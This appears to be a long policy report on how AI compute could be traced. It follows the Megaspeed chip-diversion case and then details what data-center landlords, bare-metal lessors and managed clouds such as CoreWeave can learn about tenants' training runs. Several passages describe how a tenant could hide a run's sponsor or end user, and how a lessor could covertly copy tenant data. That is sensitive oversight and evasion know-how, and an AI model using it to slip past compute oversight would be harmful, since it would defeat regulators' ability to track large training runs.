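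### A search in Indonesia

Also in early 2026, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. They found no GPUs, only server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked. The Straits Times' account, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), relies on one anonymous senior Indonesian official. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably passed through Indonesia and that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. The police have not confirmed any of this.

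The Straits Times describes a police search of the subsidiary's office, where nobody would expect to find thousands of GPUs. The newspaper's reporters traced the company to another data center firm's office in South Jakarta and learned that it also rents space in a data center on an industrial estate about 45 kilometers away. Unused racks in that space would be more telling than an office without GPUs.

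Shipping records show that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). The imports and the empty racks together justify asking where the chips went. They don't show that the chips went to China, because Megaspeed could have moved them to another hall in Indonesia or to Malaysia. The owner of the rented data center may have records of what Megaspeed delivered and how much power it used, which could help answer the question.

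Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that his country lacked full information on the chips' final destinations and was still working with the US to identify the end users, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

### The Entity List and DayOne's exit

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive goods under US export controls. BIS will review license applications with a presumption of denial. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* identifies the six as Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, a Thai subsidiary, and Alibaba's Apex, which had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says the company never diverted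 chips. The Indonesian subsidiary isn't among the seven.

BIS based the listing on a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that they had broken the law. The listing doesn't order anyone to evict them, and a Malaysian host that supplies floor space and electricity isn't selling its tenant chips. But BIS regards "transactions of any nature with listed entities" as a red flag, and Malaysia's trade ministry has said that the country's investment agency will advise data center operators not to host the seven companies.

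The next day, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, the same period the US had just given data center operators to obtain licenses under new rules. According to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, which carried Bloomberg's report, DayOne had put a multibillion-dollar US stock market listing on hold and would have to remove all links to Megaspeed to win investors back. DayOne did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

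The timing strongly suggests that the government listing prompted DayOne to act. Press reports had named Megaspeed for 13 months, and Bridge had left nine months earlier, with no publicly known response from DayOne. DayOne may have been reviewing the tenant privately, or it may not have connected Speedmatrix with Megaspeed at first, though a search of company registries would probably have revealed the link. The listing named Speedmatrix itself, which removed any doubt about the connection.

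### The wording lenders wanted

Bridge's removal of Megaspeed led US banks that had lent to its Malaysian business to tighten their loan documents against possible violations of US law, according to Hindustan Times. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), a blog repost and therefore a weak source for loan terms, reports that wording on export controls and the Entity List, which Citi and JPMorgan added to Bridge's proposed $6.6 billion loan, could let them declare a default if a violation came to light.

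The banks have a legal reason to care, because BIS warned financial institutions in October 2024 that its rules also cover the financing of transactions that violate export controls (Mondaq, *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement*, 2025). Robson (2025) warns in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* that hosts could also be liable for restricted GPUs or sanctioned end users in their buildings, even if they are non-US operators that only house their tenants' servers. He advises hosts to know which GPUs are there, who owns them, who has access and for what purpose.

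Such a clause can be precise, as another borrower's papers show. GMI Cloud, a neocloud, has been seeking $300 million to buy chips for a data center in Thailand that would serve the Chinese company Tencent. Under one proposed term, it would have to repay everything early if the US put Tencent on a list of restricted parties. A clause like that is easy to apply because the bank only has to check the list, but it would not have applied to Megaspeed until November 2026, about two years after the Commerce Department opened its investigation. A general promise to comply with the law applies from the first day, but the bank needs another way to learn that the borrower or its tenant has broken it.

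Since the new US rules, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks have pressed data center clients for details of who uses their chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects operators to pass these questions on to their customers. He says in The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) that operators may ask customers to name the users of the capacity and to report changes of ownership or use. A host that asked would have end users' names, perhaps for the first time, but only on the tenant's word.

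### A serial number in Shanghai

Loan papers also provided the most specific hardware evidence so far, though it comes from Shanghai, not from either landlord's data hall. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company that describes itself as a Megaspeed service provider, offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $13 million). The lender, Shanghai Innovation Bank, included the rack's serial number in documents it filed with Chinese regulators in November 2026.

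Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers and racks around Nvidia's chips. The model name in the database matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72 rack. Gigabyte declined to tell the reporters whom it had sold the rack to or when, citing company policy, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg's article as published by The Straits Times.

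The lookup shows that Gigabyte made a rack with that number and that it was a restricted model. According to the filing, a borrower claimed to have the rack in China and a bank accepted it as collateral. The borrower could have copied the number from a rack somewhere else, although a bank lending this much would probably have sent someone to check. The serial number identifies the whole rack, so it can't show whether all 72 original chips are still inside.

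The number and the database don't show who first bought the rack or how it reached Shanghai. Gigabyte's sales records should identify the first buyer, which may have been a distributor in a country where the sale was legal. An investigator would then have to trace each resale through the seller's invoices. Another firm at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, reported 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so those servers are harder to trace.

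The evidence connecting the site to Megaspeed is circumstantial. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors an image of this project and described it as its largest data center, without naming the country. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there.

One record connects the site with Malaysia. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia of roughly 42 units, at about $264,000 each. The customs document described the goods as storage chassis but listed the product code for computing servers, and the price fits servers with Nvidia's H100-generation chips. Bloomberg's account doesn't identify the sender or the building the shipment came from.

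Malaysian landlords might be able to help trace the Shanghai rack. A GB300 rack stands two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so loading dock staff would probably notice one leaving. If a host's technicians had ever inventoried the tenant's equipment, an investigator could search the list for the Shanghai rack. A match would place it in that hall on a particular date. Finding no match would mean little, because a tenant need never request an inventory.

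## A rented bare-metal server: what the lessor still controls

Unlike Megaspeed's landlords in Malaysia, a bare-metal lessor owns the servers. It can read sensors inside them and knows each machine's serial number. But the tenant installs the operating system, so the lessor has no account on the machine and can't list its files or running programs.

Oracle, a US software company that also runs a large cloud business, advertises that it installs "zero software" on its bare-metal servers, meaning no hypervisor and no agents (background programs that report to the operator). Tenants can bring their own operating system, and the available GPUs include Nvidia's H100 and GB200. Smaller lessors can build a similar service on NCX Infra Controller, software that Nvidia publishes for companies renting out GPU servers. Nvidia's *Overview* of the software gives "The machine is untrustworthy" as its first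 design principle, and its second is that lessors impose no operating system requirements. A lessor that follows these principles treats a rented server as a possible source of attacks and manages it from outside.

### The management controller

A server's management controller keeps running while the rest of the server is off, as long as the power cable is live. Operators reach the controller through Redfish, a standard interface for managing hardware. According to Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*, an administrator of a DGX B200 server can use Redfish to read temperatures and power draw, list drives and expansion cards, read a log of hardware events and cap the power. In normal service, a lessor mostly wants to know whether a fan is failing or a machine has switched itself off.

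Newer controllers can supply much more. For its GB200 system, Nvidia lists readings of each GPU's power, temperature, energy use and memory use, its activity in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and how much data it exchanges over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a rack. Many climate and physics simulations rely on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, so a lessor could often use these readings to tell the two apart, which a host couldn't do with its power meter. The readings would be less help in separating training from inference, since both mostly use low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia warns that the available readings change with hardware and firmware, so a lessor with older servers may get little beyond power and temperature.

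A tenant can't easily withhold these readings by refusing to install an agent. *GPU internal RM issues GPUGetCurrentSMUtilizationV2 logged in BMC event log during boot*, a support note from the server supplier DataON, explains that the controller polls the GPUs continuously, even when no operating system is running. The GPU's firmware always supplies the temperature, power and serial number. Utilization becomes available only after the operating system loads Nvidia's driver, but a tenant needs that driver to do any AI work on the GPU. Until the driver loads, each failed utilization query leaves an error in the controller's log, so clusters of these errors show roughly when the machine restarted or ran without a driver.

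Because the controller can read serial numbers, a lessor can count its GPUs remotely. Version 2.1 of Nvidia's software for lessors also raises an alert when a GPU is missing from a server. In Malaysia, any such alert would have gone to Megaspeed, not to its landlords.

Oracle's tenants can't see everything a lessor could collect about their servers. They automatically get the readings in Oracle's *Infrastructure Health Metrics*, which cover faults in the processors, memory, network interface and management controller. Oracle also emails the tenant's administrator within one business day of a fault, according to *Compute Health Monitoring for Bare Metal Instances*. But the GPU utilization and power figures in *High Performance Computing Metrics* are available only if the tenant runs a plugin, which samples them every ten seconds. A tenant who declines the plugin knows that Oracle isn't collecting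 readings that way, but can't tell from inside the server whether Oracle collects similar ones through the management controller.

None of these hardware readings contains a file, a model weight or the name of a job. Figures such as a job's running time and the number of GPUs it uses come from cluster software, which a bare-metal tenant normally runs itself, though the operator runs it on a managed cluster. Text from the operating system can still reach the lessor through the console. Oracle's *Troubleshooting Compute* describes a console history that includes recent error messages from the operating system. When Linux runs out of memory, for example, it shuts down a program and prints its name. That name will often be just "python", but the login prompt usually shows the machine's name, which the tenant chose and which may contain a company or project name.

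How long these records survive depends on the lessor. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) reported security researchers' warning that changes one tenant made to a server's management controller could remain for the next tenant. IBM (2019) responded by reinstalling each controller's factory firmware, erasing its logs and regenerating its passwords before giving the server to another customer. This protects the next customer, but it also removes the machine's records of the previous customer's restarts and faults. After the handover, an investigator can find those records only if the lessor had already copied them to a central system.

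### Firmware and provisioning records

Firmware is the software stored in a server's components, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Oracle wipes and reinstalls firmware whenever it provisions a new server or sets up a new customer. Nvidia's software for lessors updates firmware automatically, blocks tenants from the management interfaces and cleans machines between tenants. It also supports measured boot, in which each stage of the startup sequence records a digital fingerprint of the next stage before running it. The lessor can compare the fingerprints with the expected values to detect changes to the startup software, but the fingerprints don't cover the programs the tenant runs after startup.

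The provisioning service, which assigns servers to customers, holds the records most likely to identify someone. Its log typically includes the account that made the request, the time, the server type, the operating system image and when the customer returned the server. From the number of servers and the length of the rental, the lessor can calculate an upper limit on the computation, without guessing the chip count from megawatts as a colocation host does. A single request can cover a whole rack, as in Oracle's *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud*, which describes an automated request that launches 72 GB200 GPUs.

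Tenants also disclose information when they name servers and supply login keys. Oracle's records attach a "friendly name" to each server, and a tenant might choose one like "acme-pretrain-017" for convenience. Tenants usually supply a public login key as well, so that their engineers can connect to a new machine. By default, the common tool for making these keys adds a comment containing the engineer's user name and computer name. If a reseller's order includes a key from an engineer at its customer, the comment may reveal the customer's name to the lessor. A careful tenant would remove the comment, and a reseller might install its own keys first and add its customer's later, where the lessor can't see them.

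### Network cards and storage

A lessor can also place its own computer between the tenant's server and the network. Oracle uses a custom network card, called a SmartNIC, to isolate each customer's network, and it also handles storage traffic outside the server. Nvidia's version is the data processing unit (DPU). According to Nvidia, the lessor can manage the DPU over a separate network, through the DPU's own management controller. In the setup Nvidia's software guide describes, the tenant's virtual network runs on the DPU and the lessor's network controller programs its routes. A tenant can therefore have full control of the operating system without controlling the card its traffic passes through.

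From this position, the lessor can record which addresses a server communicates with, when, and how much data it sends and receives. These records may include logins by researchers who never enter the building and so don't appear in its door log. If a reseller's servers receive logins every weekday from an address registered to a car maker, then download 60 terabytes from the same company's storage, the lessor has good reason to think the car maker is the end user, or at least a supplier of data. If the engineers connect through the reseller's own login server or a commercial VPN, the lessor sees only that intermediary's address. In either case, encryption normally hides the contents of the traffic.

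The storage records depend on where the tenant keeps its data. For a drive inside the server, the lessor's controller shows the drive's model and health but not its files. If the tenant rents a network storage volume, the lessor's equipment handles each request and can log which volume was accessed, the position on it, the number of bytes and the time. If the tenant uses the lessor's object storage, a service that stores files under names, the request normally includes the file's name too.

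Training runs leave a recognizable pattern in these requests, because they regularly save a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, in case something crashes. A full checkpoint often contains three 32-bit numbers for every parameter: the weight itself and two values that the training method tracks for it. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that comes to:

400 × 10^9 × 3 × 4 bytes = 4.8 terabytes

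A lessor that sees its tenant write 4.8 terabytes every few hours could therefore estimate the model's size without opening a file. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because some developers store each number in fewer bytes or leave out the extra values. A database backup can also produce large, regular writes.

### Servers that work as one group

A single server is weak evidence of a large training run. Take a server with eight H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed for 90 days:

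8 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 operations

It would take about 460 such servers to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in the same time. The tenant of one server could be training a small model, answering requests or contributing to a much larger run, and the readings might look similar in all three cases.

A tenant training one large model on hundreds of servers needs them to exchange results very quickly. Clusters do this with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving its main processor. Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* describes clusters of up to 4,096 servers with eight GPUs each, or 32,768 GPUs in total. At the same efficiency, a full cluster of H100s would pass the European threshold in about ten days.

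Rented servers can't exchange data over the cluster network until the lessor connects them. In a cluster that uses InfiniBand, a type of network built for linking servers at high speed, a program called the subnet manager assigns servers to partitions, and servers in different partitions can't exchange data. Ethernet clusters use virtual networks for the same purpose. Inside a GB200 rack, the lessor can also partition the NVLink connections. Each configuration lists the machines that can work together, and the lessor can match those machines with the accounts that rent them. The lessor also knows where each machine is in the cluster network. Oracle's programming interface, as documented by Pulumi (2024), a maker of infrastructure software, gives this location as an island, a network block and a local block for each bare-metal host.

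A group of 1,000 servers on one fast network is much better evidence of a large run than 1,000 separate rentals, because fast connections at that scale are expensive and few other workloads need them. But it isn't proof, because the configuration would look the same if the tenant ran a hundred small experiments on the group.

Traffic records can show how much of the group is working together. Oracle's newer network metrics give 13 counters per minute for each RDMA card, or 208 readings a minute for a server with 16 cards. They include the packets each card sends and receives, labeled by cluster, island and server serial number. The tenant has to enable monitoring to get these metrics, but the lessor can measure traffic without the tenant's help, using counters on the switches it owns. If all 1,000 servers send bursts to one another at the same moment every few seconds, they are probably not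 running a hundred unrelated experiments.

*LLMPrism* (2025) shows that a network operator can learn a lot about a training job without running software on the servers. The tool diagnoses slow training jobs using only network flows, which are records of how much data passes between pairs of machines. On a production training platform, it identified individual jobs, worked out how each job divided the model among the GPUs, and reconstructed a timeline of the training. But it was built for platforms where customers were already training language models and had no reason to disguise it, so the result is weaker evidence that a lessor could recognize training among arbitrary workloads or catch a tenant who was trying to hide it.

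The network configuration might also expose a sponsor who splits a run among several accounts. If three apparently unrelated companies each rent 300 servers to train one model together, they will probably have to ask the lessor to connect their groups of servers. That request would link the three names, as a cross-connect order links two tenants in a colocation hall. They could use the ordinary internet instead, but training would be much slower unless they changed their methods to exchange less data. A sponsor who rents through one reseller would not need to make such a request, since all the servers belong to the reseller's account.

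### Taking a machine offline or opening it

Everything so far comes from equipment that a lessor runs anyway, but to get a tenant's files it would have to do something outside normal service. It could do some of this remotely through the management controller, which lets an administrator force a restart, change which drive or network address the server starts from, and attach a disk image over the network. These functions exist for repairs and reinstallation, but a lessor could use them to start its own operating system on a rented machine.

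| Action | What the lessor might obtain | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server from the lessor's own system | Files on local drives | The server disappears from the tenant's cluster, and any job using it probably stops |
| Open the server and remove its drives | The same files | The same outage, plus a door log entry and perhaps a case sensor reading |
| Copy a network storage volume | Data and checkpoints on that volume | Entries in the lessor's own storage logs |
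| Copy traffic at a switch or DPU | Unencrypted data passing between servers | Changes to the lessor's own network settings |

Encryption with a key that only the tenant holds would make the copied files unreadable. A restart also clears the server's memory, where the current weights are, and in a large run one server's local drives often hold only a fragment of the model. Copying network traffic avoids the restart, but a server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send up to 400 gigabytes a second, or about 1.4 petabytes an hour. The most useful files for identifying the end user are much smaller, such as a list of user accounts or a configuration file containing the company's name.

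Tenants are more likely to notice the first two actions than the last two. When a server drops out of a run, the tenant's logs record the time, and its engineers will probably ask why. The lessor's controller may also record the event, since the readings Nvidia lists for the GB200 include the time of the last reset and a sensor for an opened case. A lessor could delete its own records, though probably not the tenant's. If the lessor copied a storage volume, the tenant might never find out unless someone audited the lessor or one of its employees reported the copying.

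Reading a tenant's disk without permission would breach an ordinary confidentiality clause and could, in many countries, be a crime under computer misuse laws. An unannounced restart might also breach the lessor's availability commitments. A court order can change the legal position, but it would not remove the traces on the tenant's side.

Oracle's staff don't need to log in to a tenant's operating system to take a bare-metal server out of service for planned maintenance. According to Oracle's *Infrastructure Maintenance*, the company sets a date 14 to 16 days ahead and notifies the tenant. Within 24 hours after that date, it stops the server, moves the tenant's system to a healthy machine and restarts it. The automatic move works only for certain standard server types running Oracle's Linux images. Tenants who brought their own image have to move their systems themselves.

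Heim and colleagues also propose that providers act as enforcers, restricting or cutting off customers who break the rules. A bare-metal lessor could switch off their servers through the management controller without reading any data. It could also slow the servers down, since Nvidia's *Redfish API* lets an operator cap the power of whole servers and individual GPUs.

Tenants sometimes send the lessor data from inside the server. Oracle's *High Performance Computing (HPC) and GPU Host Debug Logs Collection Script* (2024) describes a script that gathers a server's logs in one place, which support staff can point a customer to when a GPU server fails. These logs often include machine names, user names and error messages from the tenant's programs. A tenant who attaches them to a support ticket may tell the lessor more about who is using the server than months of temperature and power readings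 would.

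## A managed GPU cluster: job logs, telemetry and invoices

A bare-metal lessor has to infer a training run from power draw, switch counters and the size of regular writes. A neocloud that runs the cluster for its customer usually has a log entry that lists the run's name, start time and servers. CoreWeave publishes detailed documentation of its managed service, and its contract with Meta is public, so we can follow one job through its records.

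Suppose a software contractor rents 2,000 H100 GPUs from CoreWeave for 30 days to train a language model. An insurance company has commissioned the model and will own it, but none of its staff log in. The contractor is the customer and the end user, and the insurer is the sponsor. At eight GPUs to a server, the job fills 250 servers. At 35 percent of peak speed, it performs:

2,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 operations

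That is a large commercial job, though less than a fifth of the European Union's threshold.

### Sign-up, contract and payment

When the contractor opens an account, the neocloud may collect a name, company name, address, email address and phone number, according to CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy*. It can also record the IP address, browser type and access time of each visit to its websites.

Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last changed in June 2022, the company charges invoices below $20,000 to a credit card and requires bank transfers for larger ones. The example job uses 1.44 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $2.9 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so the payment has to come from a bank account in somebody's name. Outside processors handle the payment details and CoreWeave doesn't store full account information, so an investigator may need to ask the processor or the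 bank for the rest. If the insurer paid the invoice itself, the payment would expose it, but more likely the insurer pays the contractor and the contractor pays CoreWeave.

Customers on the standard terms also declare that they are not in a sanctioned country or on a US list of prohibited parties. Larger customers negotiate their terms, and CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has a broader clause on identity. Meta warrants that it has "accurately identified itself" and has given no inaccurate information about itself or its End Users, defined as individuals who use the service on the customer's behalf or through its account. A contractor that signed the same clause could leave the insurer unmentioned without breaching it, because the insurer's staff never use the account.

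Resale can put another company between CoreWeave and the people using its service. Meta may not rent out the service without written approval, but another master agreement that CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator lets the customer use the service to serve its own customers. Where CoreWeave authorizes resale through a partner program, its standard terms treat the reseller as the customer.

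### The scheduler's entry

CoreWeave offers its customers Slurm, a widely used scheduler that queues jobs and assigns them to servers. CoreWeave runs it on Kubernetes, software that places programs on a cluster's machines and restarts them when they fail. To start the job, one of the contractor's engineers asks Slurm for 250 servers and gives the job a name.

The entry then appears on a dashboard that customers use to follow their work. CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics* lists the dashboard's fields, including the job's number and name, the user, the Slurm account (a label that clusters often use to charge jobs to a team or project), the partition (the group of servers the job runs in) and the number of GPUs. A timeline shows when the job was waiting, running or canceled. The dashboard also shows which organization owns the cluster, so the contractor's company and the run appear on the same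 screen.

The example entry might show a job named "claims-llm-70b" running on 250 servers from 3 March to 2 April. The word "claims" would be a decent hint that an insurer is involved, but the engineer could just as easily have named the job "test7", which would give no hint of the tenant's industry.

In the data behind the dashboard, CoreWeave labels each job with a numeric user ID rather than a user name. Matching the ID to a person requires the cluster's user directory, which the contractor normally maintains and can change.

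Large runs are easy to find because, CoreWeave says, one of its dashboards charts the ten largest running jobs by number of servers. Customers see only their own organization's data, but CoreWeave operates the platform that stores everyone's, so it could presumably make the same list across all its customers. The list would miss programs that customers run directly on Kubernetes, since these leave no Slurm entry.

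### What the GPU readings suggest

CoreWeave installs Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, a monitoring program, on all its servers, and the readings are available without any setup, according to CoreWeave's *Hardware observability*. Oracle's bare-metal tenants, by contrast, can decline the plugin that collects similar readings. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* explains what many of these readings are for.

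GPU utilization measures the share of time the chip had work to do. Training, a popular chatbot or a physics simulation could each keep it near 100 percent for a month. A finer metric tracks activity in the chip's streaming multiprocessors, its main computing blocks, but it counts a block as active even while the block waits for data. CoreWeave regards an average of 0.8 or more on this metric as necessary but not sufficient for effective use.

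Tensor core activity is better evidence of the kind of work. Tensor cores are circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks, so a high reading makes AI much more likely than video rendering. Nvidia's program breaks the activity down by number format. Integer activity suggests inference, because operators often convert finished models to 8-bit integers to make them cheaper to run. Activity in the 16-bit formats could come from either training or inference.

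The amount of memory in use often doesn't show whether a job is training or inference, because many programs reserve nearly all of the memory when they start. Training generally needs more memory for the same model, since it must hold the weights, the intermediate results used to adjust them, and the extra values that the training method tracks. Inference needs the weights and a working record of the conversations in progress. Comparing how busy the memory and the computing blocks are can help. Nvidia notes that high memory activity with moderate computing activity suggests a job held back by its memory. Text generation often looks like this, because the GPU has to read most of the model again for each new piece of text.

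A GPU draws more power when it does more arithmetic. A colocation host can see a large training run's power swings only in the combined load of the hall, but a neocloud can measure them chip by chip if it samples often enough. The monitoring program also keeps a running total of each GPU's energy use since the driver was last loaded, so gaps between samples do not affect the total. Nvidia suggests using this total to see which workloads or tenants use the most power. Temperature follows power with a delay. On CoreWeave's dashboard, temperature dips may coincide with bursts of writing to storage, when a training job pauses to save a checkpoint.

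Traffic over NVLink indicates whether neighboring GPUs are working together. Eight GPUs that each run their own small model exchange almost no data, while eight that share one large model exchange data constantly, whether they are training it or using it to answer requests.

PCIe connects each GPU to the rest of the server, including the main processor and usually the network cards. A burst of PCIe traffic at the start of a job is consistent with loading a model and its data. When a job spans many servers, the results they exchange typically cross PCIe too. Steady, heavy traffic on both NVLink and PCIe therefore suggests a job running on more than one server, although a program that constantly reads new data from storage could produce a similar pattern.

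None of these readings is conclusive alone, so a classifier has to combine them. Rahman and Tajdari did this and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

A newer group of panels shows cooperation between GPUs more directly. GPUs combine their results through Nvidia's NCCL library. In the November 2026 version of CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics*, the dashboard reports the speed and delay of these exchanges, grouped by how many GPUs take part. One panel covers groups of 512 or more, so data there means at least 512 GPUs are working together. But the panels stay empty unless the cluster runs CoreWeave's tool for finding GPUs that fall behind the others.

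### Why the dashboard overstates the computation

The dashboard also converts tensor core activity into operations per second. CoreWeave warns that this figure is a poor guide to the computation a model actually used, so multiplying it by the length of a run does not give a reliable total to compare with a legal threshold. For an H100, the panel uses the chip's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. It also counts tensor cores as working at full speed whenever they are active.

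The error matters near a threshold. Suppose the contractor's job ran for 90 days instead of 30, with the tensor cores active half the time. Adding up the panel's figures gives:

2,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations

If the job really ran in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 percent of peak speed, the total is:

2,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^24 operations

The panel would put the run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 when its real total was about half that. The date of the record also matters. In June 2026 CoreWeave described the panel as assuming an H100. By November the panel used a different figure for each GPU model, such as 5,000 trillion operations per second for the newer GB200 and 624 trillion for the older A100. It still used the H100's figure for unrecognized chips.

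### Faults, files and outbound traffic

CoreWeave's Mission Control system automatically watches for hardware and network faults. Its alerts about machines can also reveal how a job is organized. In an example that CoreWeave publishes, Slurm withdrew one server after a GPU memory error, and the computing rate on the dashboard fell from 500 quadrillion operations per second to zero. Unrelated experiments would not all stop because one server failed, so a history of such stoppages is good evidence that the servers were working on a single task.

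Storage traffic shows the regular checkpoint writes that a bare-metal lessor can also see. According to CoreWeave, a larger spike typically comes first, as the job loads the model and data. Customers can also break down their billable storage by bucket, a named container for files, and the contractor might well name one after the insurer. Logs of who opened which file are harder to get. For object storage, CoreWeave's *Audit logging* tells customers to contact support to enable them.

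When the training ends, the contractor has to deliver the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes if it has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each. A transfer of that size from the cluster to an address registered to the insurer would be some of the best evidence available. CoreWeave's data processing units are well placed to record the destination, though the network metric in CoreWeave's *Usage monitoring* counts only the public IP addresses a customer has reserved. If the contractor copies the model to its own office before sending it to the insurer, CoreWeave can see only the contractor's address.

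### Support messages and the bill

When the job crashes, the contractor will probably write to support. CoreWeave says it may collect the contents of messages, their attachments and its Slack conversations with customers. An engineer who wants a quick answer might mention that an insurer is waiting for the model, and an attached error log may contain folder or dataset names. CoreWeave also requires customers on trial access to take part in periodic check-ins about their usage.

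CoreWeave's *Billing insights* describes a page where customers can see their daily use of GPUs, processors, storage and network, by product and zone. Another view divides GPU hours among reserved, on-demand and other kinds of capacity. CoreWeave lists measured usage separately from billable usage and gives a reason for each difference, such as a trial or compensation for a fault. An investigator who wants to know how much a customer used should ask for the measured figure, since a free trial might not appear in the amount due.

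The compute metric counts running servers, so the contractor's 250 servers add up to 180,000 server-hours over 30 days whether they train one model, run fifty experiments or sit idle. CoreWeave labels the metric with the cluster's name and the organization's ID. To find the job behind a charge, someone would have to match the cluster and dates with the scheduler's entries.

### How long the records last

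CoreWeave publishes short retention limits for its logs and readings. The figures in the table come from its *Service levels and limits*, privacy policy and terms of service. The audit logs include one for actions in the web console and one for commands to Kubernetes, and customers can forward both elsewhere.

| Record | What it could identify | Published retention |
|---|---|---|
| Account details and support messages | The contractor and its staff, perhaps a client | As long as CoreWeave has a business need or legal duty |
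| Audit logs | Accounts and the times of their actions | 3 months |
| Metrics, including GPU readings and Slurm labels | Machines, job names and user numbers | 3 months |
| Other platform and application logs | Error messages and program output | 7 days |
| The contractor's files | Anything the contractor stored | Up to 180 days after it asks for deletion |

According to the October 2026 version of its *Service levels and limits*, CoreWeave deletes logs and readings within one or two days after they reach their retention limit. The example job ended on 2 April, so its readings would be gone from CoreWeave's platform by about 4 July. An investigator in August would still find the contract, the invoices and probably the support messages, but would struggle to show what the 250 servers had done.

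The data can survive longer in some cases. If the contractor forwards its telemetry to its own storage, it may end up with a better record of the run than the neocloud. A dispute over an outage could also preserve a copy, since CoreWeave settles such disputes from its own logs and monitoring reports and lets the customer audit them. CoreWeave's standard terms also allow it to preserve information in response to a valid government request, so an investigator should ask for preservation as early as possible.

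### What CoreWeave may look at

CoreWeave's standard terms let it "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes necessary for certain purposes, including answering legal requests, dealing with fraud or technical problems, and investigating possible breaches of the terms. Suspecting a breach of the acceptable use policy could therefore be enough for CoreWeave to open the contractor's files.

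Meta negotiated narrower terms. Its agreement does not list investigating a breach of contract as a reason for CoreWeave to access information, and a legal demand must be a binding court order or subpoena. CoreWeave must also notify Meta where the law permits, so that Meta can ask a court to intervene. It promises not to access Meta's files except as necessary to provide the service or as the law requires. As with single-tenant halls, the customers with the largest runs have the most power to limit the operator's access.

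Metadata gets much less protection. The agreement lets CoreWeave monitor Meta's use, compile statistics, performance information and metadata, and use them for any internal business purpose as long as they do not identify Meta. CoreWeave could probably study how many of its customers' jobs look like training, but to report that a named customer was training a large model, it would need another basis in the contract or the law.

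CoreWeave's standard terms also let it use a customer's name and logo in marketing, while under its own terms Meta must approve even an entry on a customer list. A well-known customer may therefore be missing from CoreWeave's marketing simply because its lawyers negotiated this point.

### Copies held by software vendors and lenders

Other companies can receive parts of the same record. Run:ai is Nvidia's software for sharing a cluster's GPUs among teams. In its hosted version, the part that manages the cluster runs in Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's *Compliance*, that cloud receives workload names and performance readings, the settings users submit with a job, server names and IP addresses, project and department names, and users' email addresses. Code, training data, models, checkpoints and program logs stay with the customer.

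If the contractor used this version, Nvidia might be better able than CoreWeave to identify the insurer. A submission setting can include the path to a folder such as "claims-2025", which is effectively content. If the contractor gave an insurance manager an account to watch progress, the domain in the manager's email address would probably identify the insurer. Customers can avoid sending Nvidia these details by hosting the software themselves, because the self-hosted version does not communicate with Nvidia's cloud.

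Nvidia also offers data center operators Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors the health of their GPUs. Joining is voluntary, and Nvidia says the operator installs the software itself. A program on each enrolled server reports the server's host name, public and private IP addresses, last boot time, and the serial number of each GPU. It also sends regular readings of utilization, memory, power, temperature, NVLink and PCIe. The program is read-only, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that operators can check what it collects.

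Nvidia's list for this service includes no job names or user names, so the service reveals less about people than Run:ai does, but more about hardware. With a serial number and a public IP address, Nvidia can tell roughly where a particular GPU is, although a company can route its traffic through another country. The list also includes all nine types of reading that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, but they took each reading once a second, and a service designed to spot failing hardware may sample less often.

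CoreWeave may also share personal data with vendors, its affiliates and parties to a merger or debt financing. Lenders that take its customer contracts as security would see the contractor's name in them, but would have no obvious reason to see a job log.

### Whose name is in the file

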